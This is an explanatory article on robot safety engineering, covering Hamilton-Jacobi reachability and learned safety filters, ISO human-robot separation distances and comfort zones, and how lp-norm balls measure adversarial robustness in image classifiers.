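Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, takes speed into account by replacing the present margin with the worst one still to come. It takes its name from a differential equation that describes the calculation in continuous time. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use a version in which time advances in steps. It works like this:

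1. Someone chooses a margin function ℓ(s), which is positive when the state s is acceptable and negative when it counts as failure. A common choice is signed distance, the distance to the edge of the failure region with a minus sign for states inside it.
2. For a given policy, we follow the states that would come next and note the smallest margin along the way.
3. We look for the policy that makes this smallest margin as large as possible. The result is the safety value V(s) = max over policies of the minimum over time of ℓ(s_t).
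4. The states where V is at least zero form the safe set. From any other state the system will fail, whatever it does.

For the braking car, ℓ is the gap to the wall and V is the gap minus v²/10. The slow car has a value of 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 metres, which is the room it will have left after stopping. The fast car has a value of 10 − 40 = −30 metres, so it would need another 30 metres to stop in time. The edge of the safe set lies 40 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second and 2.5 metres at 5 metres per second.

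Computers usually find V from a rule that links each state to the next, where f(s, a) is the state that follows s after action a:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

A state's value is its present margin or the value of the best future available from it, whichever is lower. The computation needed to find V on a grid of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so researchers train neural networks to approximate V for complicated systems.

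The safe set depends only on where the margin function changes sign. For a simulated car and a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres, Nakamura and colleagues used the squared distance to the obstacle's centre minus 0.25. One metre from the centre, this function equals 0.75 and the signed distance equals 0.5, but both are zero at the obstacle's edge and so give the same safe set. If V is exact and only its sign matters, the choice between them is a technical convention.

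The approximations weaken this a little. To make training converge, researchers mix a small share of the present margin into the value:

V(s) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(s) + γ·min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Suppose γ is 0.99, the current margin is 1 and the best future value is −0.005. The formula gives about +0.005, so the state counts as safe even though a slight failure is unavoidable. If the designer chose a scale that gave smaller margins to states far from the hazard, the same state could count as unsafe.

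### Emergency steering on a slippery road

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a car that suddenly meets an obstacle on a slippery road. The car can fail by hitting the obstacle or by losing stability and spinning. The margin function combines a geometric margin, based on rectangles around the car and the obstacle, with a stability margin.

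The geometric margin and the stability margin have different units, so the researchers divide each by a scale factor to make their sizes comparable, and then take a smooth approximation of the worse one. The factors do not change the sign of either margin, but they influence how much a looming spin counts relative to a looming collision, because training penalises the car more the further its value falls into the unsafe region, up to a maximum. The size of the rectangles is also a choice. They are 5 metres by 3 metres, though most passenger cars are about 2 metres wide, so the rectangles already include some clearance on each side.

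The team learned V from more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres by five professional drivers, expanded to about 4.4 million data points. The learned unsafe region stayed close to the obstacle at 10 metres per second and stretched much further along the road at 15. The low grip in the study limited braking to about 3 metres per second squared, so a car would need about 17 metres to stop from the lower speed and 38 from the higher, which may explain the difference.

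The researchers then trained steering policies in simulation, some with a cost based on V and others with a cost based only on the present margin. Over ten runs, neither kind hit the obstacle. With V, the car passed the obstacle and reached the target beyond it every time. With the present margin, it did so in only 70 per cent of runs, because reaching the target also required staying on the road and pointing roughly forwards. Looking ahead therefore did not change the collision rate, but it helped the car recover after passing the obstacle. The lowest safety value was also better with V, but that comparison is less informative because the training had targeted the same quantity.

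In a test with a real car at about 15 metres per second, both the policy trained with V and a conventional planner avoided the obstacle. The car's peak sideways speed was 0.67 metres per second with the policy and 1.24 with the planner, and its peak turning rate was 15.5 degrees per second with the policy and 32.1 with the planner. Someone who doubts these measurements can repeat the test.

### Learning the margin from labelled failures

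Many failures are hard to express as a distance. No simple formula gives how far a robot is from spilling the contents of a soft bag, for example. Nakamura and colleagues therefore learn the margin function from images. Their latent safety filter uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a representation and predicts how it will change after each action. People label images as showing a failure or not, and a second network learns from these labels to return a positive number for acceptable states and a negative one for failures. The researchers then approximate V using the world model's predictions. When the next action would bring V down to a threshold, the filter replaces that action with the safest one it has learned.

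In one simulation, the robot had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In a recorded failure, the learned margin function first signalled trouble at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, while V signalled it at step 14, when they had only begun to tip but could no longer be kept from falling.

A real robot arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The researchers recorded 1,300 trajectories, including 150 deliberate demonstrations of spilling, and labelled the images by hand. A poorly trained controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts on its own and in 4 of 15 with the filter. These counts understate the filter's benefit because they treat the loss of even one sweet as a failure. The robot lost exactly one sweet in three of the four failures with the filter, but often lost about 85 per cent of the bag without it.

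*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) addresses a further weakness of margins that come from yes-or-no labels. The earlier filter leaves the robot alone until the last moment and then takes over completely, so the task often goes unfinished. A gentler filter would choose the action closest to the robot's own plan that keeps V from falling too fast. For this to work, V must distinguish slightly safer actions from slightly riskier ones, but the output of a network trained on yes-or-no labels tends to jump from one extreme to the other at the edge of the failure region.

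They proved a bound on how steep V can be. Let L_ℓ be the steepness of the margin function, meaning the greatest change in ℓ per unit of distance between two states, and let L_V be the same for V. L_f limits how much further apart two states can be after one step with the same action. If γ·L_f is below 1, then

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γ·L_f) }

If nearby states never drift apart, L_f is at most 1 and V is no steeper than the margin function. With γ = 0.99 and L_f = 1.005, V can be about twice as steep. Once L_f exceeds roughly 1.01, the theorem no longer applies at that γ. The theorem proves that a smooth margin function is enough for a smooth value, but not that an abrupt margin always makes V abrupt. The paper's experiments did find this problem with ordinary classifiers.

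Their remedy keeps the yes-or-no labels and penalises the network for steep changes along straight lines between safe and failed examples. On a simulated car, this reduced the average largest jump in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17. They also trained V on the robot's ordinary task movements as well as on cautious ones. In 60 attempts with the bag, neither filter allowed a spill, but the robot lifted the bag 80 per cent of the time with their filter, compared with 38 per cent with the filter that takes over at the last moment.

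People decide which images show a failure, but the geometry of the model's representation determines how close other images are to failure. Nobody has judged that a particular position of the bag is halfway to a spill. This matters little if the filter only has to prevent spills, but it would matter if someone treated the resulting number as a measure of how serious a situation is.

### Who labels failure

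Nakamura and colleagues write that the earlier work asks a "stakeholder" to label the images. In the experiment with the sweets, the researchers labelled the images themselves. That was reasonable in a laboratory, where few people care much about a spilled sweet. A single sweet on the floor is a choking hazard in a home with a toddler but a nuisance in most other homes, where the residents may prefer a robot that occasionally drops one and still finishes clearing the table.

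Labels from images also leave out anything the camera does not show, though the method assumes that a person can recognise every failure from the robot's observations. A pill that rolls under a cupboard may be out of view, and a picture does not show that the noise of falling dishes woke a night-shift worker. The researchers suggest that vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, could take over the labelling. This would save labour, but somebody would still have to tell the model what counts as a failure.

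*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written description of the danger. It addresses cases where the training data contain few or no failures, because causing them would be dangerous. A language model receives a description of the task and the safety rule, and writes the cost function as a formula. The model is told to write a stricter rule than the one described, so that states near the danger also count as unsafe.

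The extra strictness has a technical purpose, which is to limit prediction error. The method predicts future states to find out which ones lead to failure, and errors build up with every step. A larger unsafe region is fewer steps away from a state where failure is already unavoidable, so the method doesn't have to predict as far ahead.

The researchers then check that the formula flags every example in a small set of known failures, if such a set exists, and that the share of safe examples it flags falls within a range the developers have set. If the share is too high or too low, the language model gets feedback and writes a new version. The method reduced violations across tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, and the researchers report safety improvements of more than 400 per cent.

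If developers choose a cut-off so that the formula flags between 5 and 10 per cent of the safe examples, the margin in metres depends on where the robot happened to go during data collection, not on how badly the hazard could hurt someone. A robot in a crowded workshop may have spent 8 per cent of its safe time within 20 centimetres of a hazard, so a cut-off of 20 centimetres would meet the target. Another robot in a large hall may have spent 8 per cent of its safe time within 2 metres of an identical hazard, so its cut-off could be 2 metres.

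With no known failures to check against, the developers' range is the only numerical test the formula has to pass. The language model proposes the cut-off, but whether it is kept depends on that range. People can at least read the formula, so someone who thinks 20 centimetres is too close can find the number and object to it. That is much harder when the margin is hidden in a network's weights.

### What reachability settles and what it leaves open

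Once someone has fixed the failure region, the way the system moves and the disturbances it must withstand, a state either belongs to the safe set or does not. A calculation of that set may still be wrong, because it relies on a model of how the system moves. For example, a safety filter that learned to handle bags of Skittles failed to prevent spills with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer.

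*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates the same problem with a simulated car. The car's world model had never seen a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast as expected, and existing latent safety filters let it hit an obstacle. The paper's filter compares each prediction with what the car then observes. When the error grows, the filter considers a wider range of possible states and acts on the worst of them, so it intervened early enough to avoid the collision. Cao and Bansal cap the width of that range, because a wider one guards against more errors but makes the car more cautious than it needs to be. Setting the cap therefore requires a judgment about how much unnecessary caution people should put up with, which measuring the model's error can't settle.

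Choosing the failure region is a value judgment whenever people disagree about what to avoid. Nearly everyone agrees that a car should not hit a wall, but for a household robot, failure might mean breaking a cup, spilling sweets or coming closer to someone than they find comfortable. The same calculation works equally well with any of these definitions.

Reachability also doesn't account for how much worse one hazard is than another. Suppose a delivery vehicle can no longer stop and must hit either a stack of empty boxes or a shop window. If the margin function is the signed distance to the nearest obstacle, the vehicle will steer into whichever obstacle it would penetrate by fewer metres, even if that is the window. To make it prefer the boxes, someone has to give the two obstacles different weights. Repair costs can help set those weights, but they don't include possible injury to a shop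 assistant behind the window.

A safe set guarantees that no failure will occur only under the disturbances the designer includes, so the choice of disturbances still implies a tolerated rate of failure. At 10 metres per second, a vehicle needs 10 metres to stop if it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and 20 metres if ice halves its braking. The designer might find from weather records that such ice occurs on one day in a hundred. Planning for it every day, without a way to detect it, slows every delivery. Leaving it out makes the safe set wrong on the icy day and puts people near the road at risk.

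## Safe and comfortable distances from people

A robot can be close enough to a person to hit them before it can stop, or close enough to bother them even though it could not hurt them. A padded robot that parks 30 centimetres from someone's face is intrusive but not dangerous, while a forklift speeding up behind someone wearing headphones puts them in danger they don't notice. Designers express both safe and comfortable distances in metres, and often use a single number for the two. Engineers can calculate a safe distance from speeds and brakes, but a comfortable distance depends on who the person is.

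### The distance that prevents a collision

The stopping distance of a car in front of a wall depends only on the car. A factory worker may keep walking towards a robot while it brakes, so the calculation has to include the worker's speed as well. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a rule for this in 2016, in a technical specification called ISO/TS 15066. Under its "speed and separation monitoring", a robot must stop when anyone comes nearer than a protective separation distance. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, give the formula:

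S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The safe distance was calculated for a robot arm that moves at up to 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.43 seconds to stop, and for a person assumed to walk at 1.6 metres per second.

| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | the person's walk while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.43) | 0.85 |
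| S_r | the robot's movement before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| S_s | the robot's movement while braking | 0.5 × 0.43 | 0.22 |
| C | how far a body part can get past the sensor unnoticed | nobody could enter unseen | 0 |
| Z_d | error in the person's measured position | allowed for separately | 0 |
| Z_r | error in the robot's measured position | from the robot's data sheet | 0.0001 |

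The total is 1.17 metres, and nearly three-quarters of it is the distance the person walks. The team calculated the braking term from the arm's average speed while slowing down, which they call a slight alteration of the specification's very conservative requirements. Using the arm's top speed throughout would make the total 1.38 metres.

The rule has since become more binding. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) traces it to section 5.14.5 of ISO 10218-2:2025, the revised standard for robot cells. The formulas are in Annex L, which is mandatory.

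Safe distances are harder to calculate for robots that walk. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a humanoid can itself approach the boundary that protects people from it, so its approach speed adds to the person's. The robot's stopping time also depends on how it keeps its balance and where it is in its stride.

### Whom the walking speed fits badly

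Reaction time, braking time and walking speed can all be measured, but someone has to choose whose walking speed to use. A runner at 3 metres per second covers 1.17 metres in 0.39 seconds, while the arm needs 0.53 seconds to stop. Protecting the runner would require a distance of about 1.9 metres.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the standard for positioning safeguards around machines, does not cover running, jumping or falling, and applies to people aged 14 and over. Its notes describe the approach speeds as proven in practical experience. An earlier edition, excerpted by GlobalSpec, warned that it used no data on children, who might move faster and be detected later by a sensor, and left the designer to allow for this.

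These exclusions make sense in a factory, where an employer can forbid running and keep children out. ISO (2025) also excludes service robots, consumer products and places open to the public from the scope of the robot-cell standard. A designer who takes 1.17 metres from a factory and applies it in a shopping centre has made a mistake, but correcting it requires a value judgment. Someone must decide how fast to assume a child will move, and assuming a higher speed makes the robot stop more often for everybody else.

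A person who cannot step back is safe under the separation rule as long as the robot stops in time. If they stand still 1.17 metres away, the arm stops with about 0.85 metres to spare. They are worse off under the other main rule, power and force limiting, which lets a moving robot touch people if the contact is gentle enough. This rule sets limits for 29 regions of the body based on pain thresholds. Hartmann and colleagues explain that it distinguishes a knock, after which the body part can recoil, from clamping, where it cannot. Someone in a wheelchair with their back to a wall is more likely to be clamped than a worker on an open floor, so a designer who pictures only the worker may plan for the wrong kind of contact.

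Svarny and colleagues combined the two rules. In the fastest collaborative arrangement they tried, the robot arm slowed to 0.42 metres per second when any part of the worker's upper body came near, and stopped only for the head. This saves the employer time at the risk of the robot bumping the worker's arm.

### Hall's zones and the mixing of two meanings

To decide what counts as intrusion, most designers start from the work of the anthropologist Edward Hall, who in the 1960s coined the term *proxemics* for the study of how people use the space between them. Hall described an intimate zone up to about 0.46 metres from a person, a personal zone up to 1.2 metres, a social zone up to 3.7 metres and a public zone beyond that. The zones describe how people treat other people, and Hall based them largely on middle-class adults in the north-eastern United States.

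Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *FRESHR-GSI*, use these zones to measure physical safety. For a robot heading straight for someone, the basic version of their index is

(d − v²/(2a) − 0.46) / (3.7 − 0.46)

where d is the distance, v the closing speed and a the robot's strongest braking. A result of 1 or more counts as fully safe, and 0 or less as unsafe.

A robot parked 40 centimetres from someone scores just below zero, which counts as unsafe even though the robot isn't moving. A robot that rolls at 2 metres per second towards someone standing 3 metres away, and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, scores about 0.17, which is above the unsafe range. But the formula has no term for reaction time, and if the robot takes half a second to react, it will travel another metre and reach the person. As a measure of injury risk, the index is too strict in the first case and too lenient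 in the second, because 0.46 metres is not a collision margin.

Pandey and colleagues criticise an older danger index because it assigns no risk to a motionless robot inside a person's intimate zone. Their criticism is fair if the risk is discomfort, but the older index was about right if the risk is injury. They let the designer replace the zone's 0.46-metre boundary with zero when a robot has to carry someone, which in effect concedes that the boundary depends on what the person has agreed to.

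### How much preferences vary

Sorokowska and colleagues (2017) compared the distances people in 42 countries prefer to keep from each other and found large differences. The distance one person accepts from a robot also changes with what the robot is doing.

In *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2027), a humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall walked towards 41 seated people, who clicked a mouse to stop it when it was as close as felt comfortable. When its arms reached 45 centimetres forward, people stopped it 31 to 36 centimetres further away than when its arms hung down, so they apparently let the hands come a little nearer than the body. The size of the room affected how comfortable people felt but had no detectable effect on where they stopped the robot, so stopping distance alone doesn't measure all of the discomfort.

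Speed also affects comfort. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 32 volunteers each met a robot five times in a hallway. Average comfort was 4.04 out of 5 when the robot moved at 1.4 metres per second and 3.56 at 2.8. Comfort rose sharply with distance around half a metre and then levelled off. Overall, comfort was only moderately related to distance and more strongly related to the projected time until a collision. That is some evidence against using metres alone, even to measure intrusion.

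Averages can also hide most of the disagreement. In *SensHRPS*, Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people to chat with a 1.87-metre-tall humanoid robot and rate their comfort out of 10 at four distances.

| Distance | Average | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 8.32 | 2.50 | 10.00 |
| 1.5 m | 7.71 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 m | 7.74 | 2.83 | 10.00 |
| 0.5 m | 7.64 | 2.83 | 9.83 |

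At every distance, at least one person was very uncomfortable. Someone who saw only the averages might still conclude that half a metre is fine, because the average rating there was less than one point worse than at 2 metres. The robot stayed in place while each person started 2 metres away and was moved closer for each new conversation. People may therefore have got used to the robot, which would hide part of the effect of distance.

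These three studies had 92 participants in total, all aged 18 to 44, so we can learn little from them about how close a robot should come to a child or a frail patient.

### Personal space in a robot's reward

A designer can put such distances into the reward from which a robot learns. Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, surround each person with a cost that depends on the distance d:

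cost(d) = Σ A · exp(−(d − μ)² / (2σ²))

The sum runs over four zones based on Hall's.

| Zone | Centre μ (m) | Spread σ (m) | Weight A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Personal | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Social | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Public | 2.60 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The penalty is about 0.62 where the person stands, 0.41 at half a metre, 0.22 at 1 metre and 0.06 at 2 metres. It is the same for everyone and in every direction.

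The formula 1 − e^(−total) then converts the summed penalties for several people to a value between 0 and 1. A spot half a metre from one person gets 0.34, and a spot half a metre from two people gets 0.56, so the second person adds only about two-thirds as much as the first. This keeps the numbers manageable in a dense crowd, but it also gives the robot a smaller penalty for each person it disturbs there.

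The robot's own cost C is an average of this map over the area it can sense, with nearer spots counting for more. At each step, the robot's reward includes −15 times the change in C. If C rises by 0.1 as the robot passes someone, it loses 1.5, and when C falls by 0.1 it gets 1.5 back. Without discounting, the two cancel. If later rewards shrink by 1 per cent per step and C falls ten steps after it rose, the intrusion lowers the robot's total reward by about 0.14, compared with a reward of 10 for reaching its goal.

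The reward nevertheless improved the team's social measures in simulation, perhaps because it gives the robot immediate feedback during training. Those measures track distance and smoothness, and only in runs where the robot reached its goal. They don't include reports of feeling crowded, which simulated pedestrians can't give.

*SAP-CoPE* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives people more space in front than behind, because people mind an approach from the front more. It adopts advice from earlier research to make the front twice as large, but its printed formula doubles the variance of the cost rather than its reach, so a given level of cost extends only about 1.4 times as far in front as behind. The paper also cites advice that the size should depend on age and gender, but uses one size for everybody to keep the focus on the overall system. Soualhi and colleagues chose a round field because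 it worked better in training. Neither team chose its shape by asking the people the robot would pass.

### What one distance does to people at the extremes

Suppose the closest approach people will accept is normally distributed, with an average of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. A robot that stops at the average comes too close for half of them. Satisfying 80 per cent would mean stopping at 1.25 metres, and satisfying 95 per cent would mean stopping at about 1.5 metres. Gao and colleagues report their boundaries at 80 per cent, which range from 0.88 to 1.47 metres depending on the robot's arms. One person in five would still want to stop the robot sooner, and on a hospital ward that person may meet the same robot ten times a day. The data don't determine whether one in five is an acceptable share.

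Averaging across the people in one room has a similar effect. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, three people near a robot have safety scores of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4. The average is 0.67, which hides the third person's low score. Pandey and colleagues instead use a smooth version of the minimum, which comes to about 0.41.

### What wider margins cost

The obvious remedy, keeping robots further from everyone, can also harm people. In a corridor 2 metres wide, a robot 60 centimetres across and a person 50 centimetres across can pass with at most 90 centimetres between them. A robot that must keep 1.2 metres away has to wait until the corridor is empty, which delays the medicine it is carrying to a patient. Ning and colleagues note that large symmetric zones can slow robots down needlessly or trap them in crowds.

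A robot that stops can still cause problems for the people around it. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, filmed cleaning robots for six hours at a large European airport. They discuss how a sudden halt can make passers-by stop too, unsure whether to go or wait. They also cite earlier findings that robots freeze in crowds when they cannot find a path clear of everyone.

Personalised margins would avoid some of this, since only people who want more room would get it, but the robot would have to identify them. Kushina and colleagues tried to infer comfort using eye-tracking glasses, and their best model classified about two-thirds of cases correctly. They counted people as comfortable at a score of about 8 out of 10 or higher, whereas the threshold in an earlier study of conversations between people was a full 10. Ning and colleagues' robot relies on ceiling sensors that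 track the posture of everyone in the room.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a system that tracks factory workers, maps where they spend their time and proposes new safety zones. The system compares the proposals on cost, cycle time and use of space. The new zones may make workers' stations safer or less cramped, but the tracking also gives their employer a record of where they stand all day.

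Some improvements don't need such a record. Gao and colleagues calculated that their robot could not come within 1.10 metres with its arms stretched out if the chance of someone intervening had to be at most 20 per cent. It could come closer if it stopped on the way and repositioned its arms, regardless of who was sitting in the chair.

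## Small changes to an input and the norm ball

People disagree about how much distance a robot should keep from them, but they can all measure it in metres. There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two pictures. To check that a small change to a picture doesn't change a classifier's answer, an engineer must first decide what counts as small. Most researchers use an lp norm of the differences between pixel values. This makes the question exact, but it can differ from the question people care about.

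### Adversarial examples and robust error

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, such as a spam email written from scratch to get past a filter. Most research uses a narrower definition. Researchers start with a picture that the classifier gets right and look for a slightly altered version that it gets wrong, where "slightly" means inside a norm ball. The norm ball around a picture x contains every picture x + Δ for which the size of the change, ‖Δ‖, is at most a fixed number ε. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an l-infinity ball with ε = 0.1 lets every pixel rise or fall by up to 0.1. An l0 ball with ε = 10 lets any ten pixels take any value.

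Researchers score a classifier f by its robust error:

L_ε(f) = E[ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1(f(x + Δ) ≠ y) ]

Here y is the correct label for x, and 1(…) equals 1 if the classifier's label differs from y and 0 otherwise. The maximum is 1 if even one picture in the ball is given a label other than y, and E averages over the pictures in the data. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5 of 100 unaltered test pictures, and each of another 20 can be altered within the ball so that the classifier mislabels it. Its ordinary error is 5 per cent, its robust error is 25 per cent, and its robust accuracy is 75 per cent.

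The formula compares the classifier's answer for the altered picture with the label of the original. This assumes that no alteration inside the ball changes what the picture shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) state this assumption in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* and examine what happens when it is false. If an alteration inside the ball turns a 3 into a 5, the formula counts a classifier as fooled if it correctly answers "5" and as robust if it still answers "3".

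### Equal distances that look different

A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection for testing classifiers, is a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in all. Suppose we make every pixel brighter or darker by 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The l2 distance from the original is √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8. Switching just 8 pixels from black to white gives almost the same distance, √8, or about 2.83.

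| Change | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every pixel | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 8 pixels switched | 8 | 8 | 2.83 | 1 |

Changing every pixel by 0.1 produces a faint haze that wouldn't change how anyone reads the digit. Eight pixels in a row span more than a quarter of the picture's width and can form a pen stroke, such as the bar that makes a 1 look like a 7. The two changes have nearly the same l2 norm. An l-infinity limit of 0.3 allows the haze and forbids the stroke, while an l0 limit of 10 does the opposite. If the digit is a dose on a handwritten prescription, haze from a clinic's dusty scanner should not change the classifier's output, but the added stroke should, because the patient's dose depends on it.

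Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested with 399 participants whether pictures that are close under a norm look alike to people. They ran a separate study for each of three norms. They asked different groups of people to name what a picture showed, rather than rate similarity, because pictures can be similar in many ways. One group saw originals, another saw versions altered to fool a neural network, and a third saw versions altered by a similar amount to mislead people as well. The l0 study used MNIST digits, and the others used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures of animals and vehicles.

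| Norm and size of change | Originals named correctly | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0, 4 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l-infinity, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the l0 study, a member of the team edited 75 digits by hand, changing roughly 35 of the 784 pixels in each, or about 4 per cent. People shown the edited digits gave the original label only 3 per cent of the time, and were about as confident as people shown the unedited digits. A small norm therefore does not guarantee that two pictures look alike.

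A small norm distance isn't necessary for two pictures to look alike either. Sharif and colleagues argue this from earlier work on slightly rotated and shifted pictures. Two such pictures, of a dog and a horse, differed from their originals in at least 3,010 of 3,072 colour values and had an l2 distance of at least 15.83, but they still plainly showed the same dog and the same horse.

The study examines what a norm ball contains, which differs from what attacks on networks usually produce. People could still read most of the pictures altered only to fool the network. Sharif and colleagues also acknowledge that lower limits might rule out the misleading pictures. They found no accepted l2 limit for changes that people cannot see, so they chose 6 and relied on the 89 per cent result to support it.

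### The trade-off between two kinds of error

Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two errors a classifier can make on a slightly changed version of a picture it classifies correctly. In a sensitivity error, the classifier changes its answer although the picture still shows what it did before. In an invariance error, the picture now shows something else, but the classifier keeps its answer. Robust error counts only changed answers, so a classifier can lower it by changing its answer less often, even when the change would have been right.

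One paper defines a distance as aligned with a task if, for any picture, every picture with the same true label is closer to it than every picture with a different one. Otherwise the distance is misaligned. In one of the paper's examples, a 3 becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. If the 3 is 20 pixels tall, moving it one pixel to the side changes at least 40 pixels, because each row of ink has a left and a right edge. Under l0, which counts changed pixels, the 5 is closer to the original than the shifted 3.

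With a misaligned distance, no choice of ε prevents both kinds of error:

1. For a picture x, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different true label, and let x₂ be the picture that this change produces.
2. Because the distance is misaligned, there can be a picture x₁ that has the same label as x but lies further away than x₂.
3. If ε is at most ε*, the ball leaves out x₁. A classifier can be perfectly robust inside the ball and still get x₁ wrong, which is a sensitivity error.
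4. If ε is larger than ε*, the ball includes x₂. A classifier that is robust throughout the ball must give x₂ the same label as x, which is an invariance error.

In the digit example, any limit large enough to cover the shifted 3 also covers the 5. A smaller limit avoids rewarding the wrong answer for the 5, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer for the shifted 3.

### A proof that held and a label that changed

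To test this on real classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues automatically altered 100 MNIST digits to look like other digits, and edited another 50 by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the people agreed on a new label. Under l0, 55 of the 100 automatic alterations succeeded, and the average change was about 26 pixels. Under l-infinity, 21 succeeded at a limit of 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. Of the digits edited by hand at a limit of 0.4, 88 per cent got a new label.

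One of the classifiers tested came with a certificate, a mathematical proof that for 87 per cent of the test digits it would give the original, correct label to every picture in the l-infinity ball of radius 0.4 around the digit. The classifier agreed with people on only about 60 per cent of the automatically altered digits (the paper gives both 60 and 63 per cent) and on 12 per cent of those altered by hand. People had relabelled 37 per cent of the automatic alterations and 88 per cent of the manual ones, so these results are about what we would expect from a classifier that never changes its answer.

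The proof was correct, but "87 per cent robust accuracy" does not mean that the classifier reads 87 per cent of altered digits correctly. A limit of 0.4 is very large for black-and-white digits. It allows someone to dim a white stroke to 0.6 and brighten parts of the black background to 0.4. With a limit of 0.5, every digit could become the same uniform grey image, and no classifier could tell the digits apart.

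When a small change led people to relabel a digit, classifiers trained to be robust agreed with them less often than an ordinary one did. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, developed a widely used way to train networks on altered pictures from inside the ball. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network trained this way with a limit of 0.3. It had a robust accuracy of 92 per cent at that limit, but it agreed with people on none of the digits that they had relabelled after changes of the same size. An ordinary network also did poorly, agreeing on 33 per cent. The comparison rests on a few dozen digits at most, but the ordinary network did better in every version of the test. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with increasing limits, agreement with people fell as the limit rose.

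A network can ignore changes that matter and still score well on ordinary test pictures. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an invented task that has two main features. The true class is +1 or −1, and the first feature is always half the class, +0.5 or −0.5. The second feature almost always equals the class in the cleaned-up training data but is nearly unrelated to it in the wider world. A classifier that uses only the second feature withstands any change of up to 0.99 and is almost always right on the test data. But a change slightly above 0.5 to the first feature reverses the true class without changing the classifier's answer.

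MNIST contains real features of this kind. Its digits are centred and straightened, and the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, though it would be a poor one for handwriting in general. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but networks trained that way with large perturbation limits still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

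### Why a perfect distance would solve the task

Lemma 4 in the paper by Tramèr and colleagues proves that finding a distance aligned with the task, the obvious remedy, is as hard as building a perfect classifier. The proof shows that either one can be used to construct the other. This makes precise a suspicion from the online dispute over hand-written distances.

Suppose we have an aligned distance for handwritten digits. We pick one example picture of each digit and measure how far a new picture is from each example. If the new picture shows a 7, alignment guarantees that our example of a 7 is the closest. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives the new picture the label of its closest example, would therefore never make a mistake.

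Suppose we have a perfect classifier. We can define the distance between two pictures as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it gives them different labels. Every picture with the same label as a given picture is then closer to it than every picture with a different label, so the distance is aligned. It isn't a metric, because two different pictures of a 7 are at distance 0. We can fix this by using 0 for identical pictures, 1 for different pictures with the same label and 2 for pictures with different labels.

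The lemma rules out an easy way to find a perfect distance, but better imperfect ones are still possible, including distances that networks learn from people's judgments. Alignment also requires every 7 to be closer to every other 7 than to any 1, however strangely people write them. A norm ball only requires that no picture within ε of the original has a different label, which may be true even for a crude distance if ε is small.

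### What researchers have found since

The experiments by Sharif and colleagues and by Tramèr and colleagues are now historical, and they used very small images. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness, and they expected the same trade-off to appear on other datasets once networks improved. They showed that the distances are misaligned for larger photographs too. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed one photograph by an l2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size was invisible.

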